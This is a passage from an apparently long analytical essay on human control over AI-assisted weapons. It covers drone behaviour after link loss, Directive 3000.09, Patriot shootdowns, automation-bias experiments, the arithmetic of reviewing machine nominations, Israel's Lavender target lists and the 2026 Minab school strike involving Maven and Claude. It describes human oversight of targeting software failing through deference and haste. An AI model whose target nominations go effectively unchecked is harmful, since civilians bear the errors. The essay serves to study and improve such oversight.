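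| Search for a new target | The attacker's troops, if it recognises them | Anyone in the search area whom the software mistakes for a target | Risk to friendly forces; strikes the commander did not want |

A drone has to navigate to return, and the jamming that cuts the link often blocks GPS as well. Zhluktenko says some systems can find their way by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. This software could also guide a drone home, though people usually discuss it as a way to reach a target.

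Often the drone would not have to go all the way back. If the link worked at 600 metres, the drone can retreat until contact resumes and ask again. That might take one of the example drone's 30 minutes. The operator should then have to approve the attack again, because the earlier decision is also a minute older.

If every drone turns away when it meets jamming, the harm to an army grows over time, because the enemy will learn to protect its tanks with jammers. Letting the drone continue removes most of that protection, but the jamming can then block an order that might have spared a bystander. Operators in Ukraine lose the signal before impact so often that any commander there who authorises an attack with target lock should expect it, and should count the unsupervised seconds as part of that attack.

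A drone that searches for a target after losing contact can cover far more ground than one sent to attack a vehicle that a person has marked. If the example drone loses contact with 10 minutes of flight left, it can fly nearly 17 km. With a view 260 metres wide, it could pass over as much as 4.4 square kilometres that no one has checked, nearly 900 times the 5,000 square metres around a marked vehicle. An expert interviewed by UNN expects operators to guide drones to an area and let them search there if contact fails. He warns that after a long flight, such as 200 km, an error could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

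The military case for drones that search is based on fighting in places where nobody expects a link to last. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that people should exercise their judgement before they deploy the weapon. This argument is more persuasive far out at sea, where a commander may be able to account for the shipping over a wide area, than over a town, where a judgement made before launch is out of date within minutes. States have discussed treaty limits on area and duration, which would matter most for drones that search.

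When a drone loses its link over populated land, the safest workable rule is that it continues only if a person has marked the target, the software has tracked that target without a break, and the time limit has not run out. Otherwise it should retreat. The rule must also apply in veto mode, where the drone would otherwise proceed because it had received no veto.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

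The Department of Defense's original directive, issued in 2012, addressed lost communications in semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. Designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the system did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could therefore stay locked on a target the operator had selected, but could not search for a new one.

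The Department of Defense's 2023 text omits that sentence, but its definitions preserve most of the effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone programmed to find and attack targets on its own after losing its link has such a mode, so three senior officials must normally approve it before development and again before fielding. Senior officials could also approve such a drone under the 2012 text, so the earlier rule was not an outright ban. Commanders need specific approval to change a drone in the field in a way that takes it outside its category, and this requirement should cover a switch from "return" to "search".

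The revision still removed a rule on what the drone must not do when the link failed, which testers could check by cutting the link on a range. The new definition depends on what the designers intended. If tracking software jumps from a marked tank to an unmarked bus, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. The 2023 text covers that case only through its general duty to minimise failures, and it lists jamming and "communications degradation" among their causes. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and criticised the removal of several references to "control", but did not mention the lost-link rule.

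The 2023 text is stricter in one respect. In 2012, a weapon had to break off or ask the operator only if it could not keep to the intended time. Now it must also do so if it cannot keep to the intended area. A drone that has lost its link cannot ask, so in either case it has to stop. But losing the link does not itself trigger this duty, so a drone that stays within its intended area and time may continue, however old the information behind the decision. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could restore the 2012 sentence and add a maximum age for a decision.

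### A cable instead of a radio link

Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that need no radio link. Each drone unspools a thin optical fibre behind it that carries the video and the commands. Jammers can't interfere with the fibre, hills don't block it, and the picture stays clear until impact.

For the example drone, a fibre would remove most of the two-second signal delay, so an abort would work until the drone was about 84 metres from the target, instead of 140. The operator who saw the crewman raise his hands seven seconds before impact would have four seconds to react, rather than two.

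The fibre also limits where the drone can fly. Spools commonly hold between 10 and 20 km, and longer ones weigh more and leave less room for everything else. The fibre can catch on trees or snap. The example drone could not make its 50 km of repeated passes while trailing a cable. Fibre suits a direct flight to something another drone has already found. Each fibre drone also needs its own pilot, so fibre doesn't help an army that wants one person to supervise many drones.

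Directive 3000.09 exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire guidance as an example. A fibre-optic attack drone that a pilot steers all the way is therefore probably exempt, including from the directive's rules on what the operator's screen must show. If the maker adds target lock in case the fibre snaps, the exemption becomes doubtful, and someone again has to decide how long the drone may fly without the pilot's control.

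## Do people in the loop catch the machine's errors?

To protect anyone, an operator with a working link and a clear picture must still notice that the machine is wrong and act on it. The best-documented failures involve Patriot, an American air defence system whose radar and computers track and classify aircraft and missiles. The operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode but can only veto launches in automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen.

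### A Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot system misclassified a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's radar screen showed the supposed missile coming directly towards them. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired.

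The symbol was wrong because Patriot's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado should have answered the identification request automatically, but its equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a limited picture of the airspace.

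*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command emphasised the failure of the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry also blamed those rules and the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which must have strengthened their trust in the system.

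Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The crew did check, and their check agreed with the machine. They also had more time than the example drone's operator, who had 44 seconds. The inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the crew couldn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. To catch a machine's error, a person needs information that the machine lacks or has misread, and this crew had almost none.

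### The second look that fired a missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this procedure in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

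On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

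An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what their training and commanders had taught them. The tactical director is a good candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone. Commanders had added an intervention point that worked only if he remembered which mode the batteries were in, and under the standby arrangement an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The arrangement would have been safer if making a launcher ready had also switched its battery to semi-automatic mode.

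Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions the Army made much earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the risk of misidentification was much lower. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. Afterwards the Army relied on it more, while reducing crews' experience and training. Hawley warned about the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. Years later, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

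Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The count leaves out false tracks that the crews recognised and ignored, so we can't use it to work out how often they caught the system's mistakes.

### What the experiments measured

Researchers can use experiments to count the errors that people miss, though under artificial conditions. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, ran some of the earliest experiments on targeting. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose quickly which missile to send.

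In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested printed sketches of a decision screen on 64 engineering students with about an hour and a half of training. One version showed data about the missiles, and another also marked the computer's suggested answers. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance, and that the suggestions created a potential for automation bias. They recommended letting software rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, because those are matters of fact. They wanted minimal automation in the final choice, because an operator might have information that was not in the software, such as an intelligence report that another target was about to appear.

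In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that people planning missile strikes used the automation significantly more often when time was short, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested what happens when a machine contradicts a person. Participants flew an imaginary drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them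 take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 Americans, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

After a disagreement, the students did little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time, and the online group did worse. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 68 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65 per cent with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. In both experiments, people who first thought they had seen civilians were less willing to change their minds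 than people who first thought they had seen enemies.

These results partly depend on the task. Participants had to rely on memory, whereas a drone operator can usually look at the picture again. Deferring was also more reasonable than it looks, because nobody told participants whether their answers were right. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would give the same answer as a robot that is right 95 per cent of the time on about eight of the 12 images. The random robot's answers matched on six, and few people would notice the difference. People who changed their answers had initially been less confident, averaging about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The experiments show that people who are unsure and cannot check tend to defer to a machine even when they don't know how reliable it is.

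Some people defer more readily than others. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

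Respondents changed their answer 23 per cent of the time when they received advice. This is much lower than the 58 and 67 per cent that Holbrook and colleagues found in the robot experiments, but it includes rounds where the adviser agreed with the respondent. If the advice was wrong half the time, it contradicted respondents in about half the rounds, however accurate they were. If, in addition, almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser supported, respondents changed their answers in about 46 per cent of disagreements, which is closer to the results of the robot experiments.

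Horowitz and Kahn also scored each respondent's knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI. They estimated that, when the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology, though the 16 per cent is uncertain because few respondents scored near the top. The study measured how often people switched, not how often they caught errors, so a low rate of switching could also mean that people rejected useful corrections.

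### Would soldiers do better?

The researchers did not specifically recruit soldiers for the student, online or nine-country experiments. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is still a fair proxy, because relatively low-ranking personnel would do this kind of identification and there is no reason to assume they would do it differently. Holbrook and colleagues are more cautious. They say their own task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

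Training could make people more or less likely to defer to the machine. In the nine-country survey, people who did better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers later, so soldiers who know their aircraft well might defer less. But the Patriot crews had been trained to trust their system, and none of the experiments trained participants to do that. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

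Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a civilian study of judgements about faces, which suggests that faulty AI advice more easily misleads people who think well of the technology. If that applies to soldiers, a commander who praises a system's reliability could make the crew worse at checking it. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to faulty advice, but 58 per cent isn't a sound estimate for a trained drone crew. The experiments also used advisers that gave short verdicts, so they don't show how people would respond to a language model that gives arguments for its answer.

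### The arithmetic of oversight

How much a reviewer reduces the machine's errors depends on the share that the reviewer misses:

errors that get through = machine error rate × share the person misses

Suppose 10 per cent of the targets a drone nominates are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these errors approves wrong targets in 5 per cent of all nominations, and one who catches a tenth does so in 9 per cent. In both cases, an army could truthfully say that a human reviews every target.

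A reviewer who often defers to the machine can miss most of its errors. Suppose a reviewer working alone would recognise 72 of every 100 wrong nominations, but gives way in 58 per cent of disagreements, as the students did on average. The reviewer then stops only about 30 of the 100. If 10 per cent of the machine's nominations are wrong, about 7 per cent of all nominations are wrongly approved, compared with 2.8 per cent without deference. The actual difference would probably be somewhat smaller, because participants whose first answer was correct were less likely to change it.

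People can also override a machine that is right. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject an algorithm despite evidence in its favour. Herrmann points out that too little trust creates unnecessary work and makes people and machine perform worse together. The table shows both kinds of mistake for invented reviewers checking 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

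| Reviewer | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches a tenth, rejects 1% of correct ones | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Catches half, rejects 5% of correct ones | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Catches half, rejects 10% of correct ones | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Catches nine-tenths, rejects 20% of correct ones | 10 | 180 | 190 |

The last reviewer makes the most mistakes but is by far the best for people on the road. Compared with no review, this reviewer prevents 90 wrongful attacks and lets 180 armoured vehicles go. Anyone who thinks one wrongful attack is worse than two missed vehicles should prefer this reviewer to none. The same habits would be dangerous in a Patriot crew facing real missiles, because each correct warning they rejected could get people at the base killed. Overall accuracy alone would hide this difference, so testers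 should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

Improving the machine makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because it is harder to stay alert for errors that are rare. If the example drone nominates a target every five minutes and one nomination in 100 is wrong, a reviewer will see a wrong one about every eight hours. The general who asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long periods when nothing unusual happens.

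Suppose that better software cuts the error rate from 10 per cent of nominations to 1 per cent, but the reviewer gets bored and catches a tenth of the errors instead of half. Uncaught errors fall from 5 per cent of nominations to 0.9 per cent, but the reviewer now stops only one error in every 1,000 nominations. An army that fields poorly tested software because a human will check it is relying on human review, which is a weaker safeguard than testing.

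### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training on past failures is the remedy with the longest record in this setting. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training, taught crews to question the system's classifications, and added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. But training was not much longer than before, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley gives no rates, so the training may have reduced such errors without eliminating them. Practising two known failures seems unlikely to prepare a crew for a different kind, which is why he recommends a wide range of difficult cases and more time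 in the job.

The evidence for a short general course on AI is weaker. If the nine-country results reflect cause and effect, such a course could bring complete beginners to the level where people defer to the machine most. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course. Teaching operators where their own system fails would be safer than teaching them about AI in general.

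Telling people that a machine may be wrong had little effect in these experiments. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and most still changed their answers when its answer differed from theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described some AI advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and the better description increased how often participants switched their answers by less than two percentage points. Neither experiment tried what designers usually propose, which is to show an uncertainty figure for each target. That idea comes largely from aviation and other civilian work. It also depends on the software registering uncertainty when it is wrong, and Patriot displayed a definite symbol for a missile that did not exist.

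The idea of asking for the person's judgement before showing the machine's comes mainly from civilian research. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of healthy meal planning in which measures to make people think more analytically reduced overreliance on AI. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own research, participants always answered before the robot did, and most still gave way when it disagreed. No comparison group saw the robot's answer first, so answering first may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough while people could change their answers afterwards.

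A stronger version would record the reviewer's first answer and treat any disagreement with the machine as a reason to hold fire. A second person who hadn't seen either answer could then check the target. This would prevent the reviewer from giving way to the machine, but it would also let more armoured vehicles escape and would take too long against incoming missiles. The design is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test it.

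Cummings and Guerlain proposed removing the suggested answer and leaving the data. They tested this on a military task, but with students and paper sketches. The approach suits choosing among missiles better than searching for vehicles, because if the drone marks nothing, the operator has to watch the whole landscape. As a compromise, the drone could mark where an object is and show its label only after the operator has decided.

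The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. The time-pressure experiment shows that hurried people use automation more, and Hawley warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who try to control each shot. Limits give operators time to check carefully, but they don't keep them alert through a quiet shift. An operator who has almost nothing to do while supervising one drone may miss an error as easily as someone rushing to supervise four.

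Seeded test errors could reduce reviewers' boredom and measure how many errors they catch. The usual model is airport security, where software inserts weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A drone unit could do the same with false nominations. Estimating the catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 seeded errors. If one nomination in 20 were seeded, the unit would have to review 2,000 nominations, which would take about 170 hours at one every five minutes.

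Seeding errors during real missions would give the most realistic results, but it is too dangerous when the drone is armed. If the operator approved a false nomination, another safeguard would have to stop the attack, and an operator who expected tests might dismiss a real ambulance as a test. Armed units should therefore seed errors in a simulator, in sessions long and dull enough to resemble a real shift.

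## Is approving an AI's target list human control?

The operator of the example drone can see the vehicle the software has marked, but an intelligence officer reviewing a list of proposed targets may see only a name, an address and a score. The decision-support system that produced the list formally works in approval mode, since nobody attacks until someone approves the target. How much control this gives the officer depends on what he can find out about a target before approving it.

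### From surveillance data to a list of names

The most detailed public description of such a system is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Israeli magazine published with its sister outlet Local Call. Its reporter interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had used AI to generate targets. By their account, the process ran roughly like this:

1. Mass surveillance supplied data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
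2. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so that it learned which features they tended to share.
3. Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant.
4. The army set a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target.
5. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person entered the family home.
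6. An officer approved the target, subject to an estimate of how many bystanders would die, and the air force bombed the house.

A separate system, the Gospel, marked buildings instead of people.

The features only correlate with being a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples for a machine of this kind: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. In peacetime, frequent moves might distinguish a militant from his neighbours. Once bombing drives most of the population from their homes, civilians also move and swap phones, so a feature that was informative in the training data can become misleading.

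People make the most important choice at the fourth step, for thousands of cases at once. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons miss it

Rules on autonomous weapons mostly concern what a weapon does after someone activates it. When an officer approves a name on Lavender's list, a pilot is sent with an ordinary bomb that doesn't select targets. According to +972's sources, the army used unguided bombs against junior suspects to save more expensive bombs. A reviewer applying a policy like Directive 3000.09 would therefore find no autonomous weapon to review, even though software may have contributed far more to the choice of who dies than it does when a Harpy drone attacks a radar.

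CSIS's proposal to count some targeting software as an autonomous weapon wouldn't close this gap, because even an officer's brief check is an intervention. CSIS also points out that the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, as well as the munitions they direct. A system is controllable if people can monitor its outcomes and correct it. That requirement is more useful for target lists, because it means someone has to count the errors.

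### What the officers said about Gaza

The officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the Israeli army marked only senior commanders to be killed in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one, and the list held a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used software to identify them.

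About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent as affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a person's score. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

The remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was whether the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and said he had "zero added value as a human". The check couldn't catch the error he considered most common, which happened when a militant had given his phone to another man, such as a son or brother. Lavender also marked police officers, civil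 defence workers and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Someone who had worked with the team that trained the software said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

The officers also described fixed allowances for killing bystanders, at first 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. B. said the number fell to five after a week and later rose again. If this is right, the army had in effect set a quota instead of having someone weigh the military value of each man against the lives of the family in his house, as proportionality requires.

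### What the Israeli military answered

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, gave the Guardian a different account. It said that the "system" is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and require someone to assess the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for every strike. The IDF also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

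One of the IDF's denials is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's words. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions, as the IDF's statement does.

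There is good evidence that Israel had software for scoring people, but the account of a 20-second check rests on sources who remain anonymous, as Fortune (2024) noted. Several of them gave +972 similar accounts, and one defended the practice, which makes it less likely that they invented it. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That supports the criticism of the data but doesn't show how long officers spent on each name. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. No independent investigator appears to have had that access.

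The two accounts conflict less than they seem, because the IDF mostly described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A unit can spend only 20 seconds on verification even when the army's rules require it to verify each target independently. Records of what each officer opened, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute.

### Twenty seconds, 37,000 times

Taking the officers' numbers at face value, the checks would need surprisingly little labour:

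37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

Twenty-six officers could do that in one eight-hour shift. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on the list.

Neither number is a count of deaths. The list changed with the threshold, and +972 doesn't report how many of the people on it the air force attacked. Its sources disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved the wholesale use of the lists only after about two weeks.

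The error rate is uncertain too. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The staff were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a civil administration as well as an armed wing. They might therefore have counted a ministry clerk as a correct result, even though the law protects him as a civilian.

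An average error rate also doesn't show how many errors officers add when they lower the threshold. Suppose 5 per cent of the 30,000 highest-scoring people, or 1,500, are errors, and the army then adds another 7,000 people to reach its total. If the error rate for the whole list is 10 per cent, 2,200 of the added people must be errors, which is nearly one in three. A commander who relied on "90 per cent accurate" would badly underestimate the error rate among the people the army added last.

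Wrongly marking 3,700 of more than two million civilians is a false alarm rate below 0.2 per cent, which makes the same software look excellent. Even a rate this low produces thousands of mistakes, because civilians far outnumber militants in Gaza. Anyone told that a target-finding system is accurate should ask what share of the people on its list don't belong there.

### The Iran war and the school at Minab

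The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

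One target that morning was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed there, most of them children. Iranian state media report 182 deaths.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the explanation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the press. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, relayed in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main American targeting database still listed it as part of the base. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Maven received the outdated listing and recommended the school as one of the targets for the first day.

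Anyone with a recent picture could have seen the mistake. According to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the site had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image in which the school did not appear. But a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, so either the staff had an older or poorer picture than the report suggests, or nobody recognised what was in it.

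Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if staff dismissed the warnings in one program because they assumed another would catch any real problem. They would be harder to reconcile if the platform with the warnings was Maven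 itself, and neither account makes clear whether it was.

Nothing published shows that AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to update. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after staff mistook its site for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have exposed the error still had the embassy's old address.

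AI's more plausible role was speeding up the process. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had helped cut hours of work to minutes. In a slower process, imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers would each have had a chance to look at a recent image. It isn't public how long anyone looked at the Minab file, what Maven displayed about it, or whether Claude helped rank it.

There was also little reason to hurry, because the school was on a list drawn up before the war began. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in an operation a government chooses to launch.

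The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. ProPublica reports that cuts removed about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team of ten shrank to one before "a handful" of the posts returned for the Iran campaign. The command's spokesman denied that only one person did this work, as the Daily Herald reported, but gave no number. Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site and that the rules did not require such a review. The cuts don't explain everything, since a former official told the Daily Herald that the military's list of protected sites was already out of date in 2024.

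Human Rights Watch (2026) applied the duty to verify targets to the Minab strike. Looking at a current image of a fixed building was plainly feasible. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the mission's report as non-binding.

The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent. In that report, an official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to hold the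 findings back until after the elections of 3 November. They do not appear to have been released.

### A human decides

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. As far as outsiders know, a person did approve the strike that hit the school at Minab, so human approval is little evidence that a decision was made well.

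The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, has the same weakness. It foresees AI initiating actions while humans only monitor, so a person might no longer approve each target but would have to notice a bad one among many. According to the Bloomberg account that NDTV carried, the doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The revision is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 version.

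The doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm, though it is unclear whether that material draws on the Iran war. A warning against over-reliance is sensible, but officers can't comply with it unless someone tells them how much checking is enough. The doctrine, as reported, doesn't specify a minimum review time or the evidence a reviewer must see. Neither does the Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

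### More information or more strikes

Defenders of decision-support systems argue that these tools give commanders and lawyers more information. Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, which no officer could read separately. Bloomberg reported that several targeting experts hope connected systems and more AI could help fix targeting problems, for example by automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and passing any anomaly to a person. Palantir has since modified its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it.

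This is the best argument for using AI in targeting, and Minab supports it. Software could have compared the database entry for every site on the list with a recent image, a tedious job that people had failed to do for years. A false alarm would have taken an analyst a few minutes to check. But as the warnings CNN described show, an alert does not protect anyone if a commander in a hurry can dismiss it. A better design would block the target until a named person had looked at current evidence and cleared it.

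B. offered a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly". Arkin made a similar case for robots that feel no anger. In Gaza, though, the people who wanted revenge could choose the threshold and how many bystander deaths they would accept, and Lavender then applied those choices to thousands of homes.

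Critics are more worried about volume. The Unit 8200 commander's book describes human beings as a "bottleneck" in producing and approving targets. Removing that bottleneck expanded the Israeli list from a few dozen names to 37,000, roughly a thousandfold increase. Even if software had halved the error rate of the old process, the new list would contain about 500 times as many mistakes. A long list can also add to the pressure to keep attacking. One officer told +972 that if his unit called off an attack, it moved straight to the next target because another 36,000 remained.

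The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the same software. An army can use the hours the software saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. The reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that commanders mostly chose to attack more targets. The technology does not force them to do this, but they can do it and still keep a promise that a human approves every target.

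### Tests of a real review

An army could use four tests to check whether its approval step counts as control. The table applies these tests to both cases, based on press reports.

| Test | Lavender, by the officers' account | Minab, by officials' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer see the underlying evidence? | No duty to look at it | The 2019 notes were in an unconnected system |
| How much time did each case get? | About 20 seconds | Not public; Maven cut hours of work to minutes |
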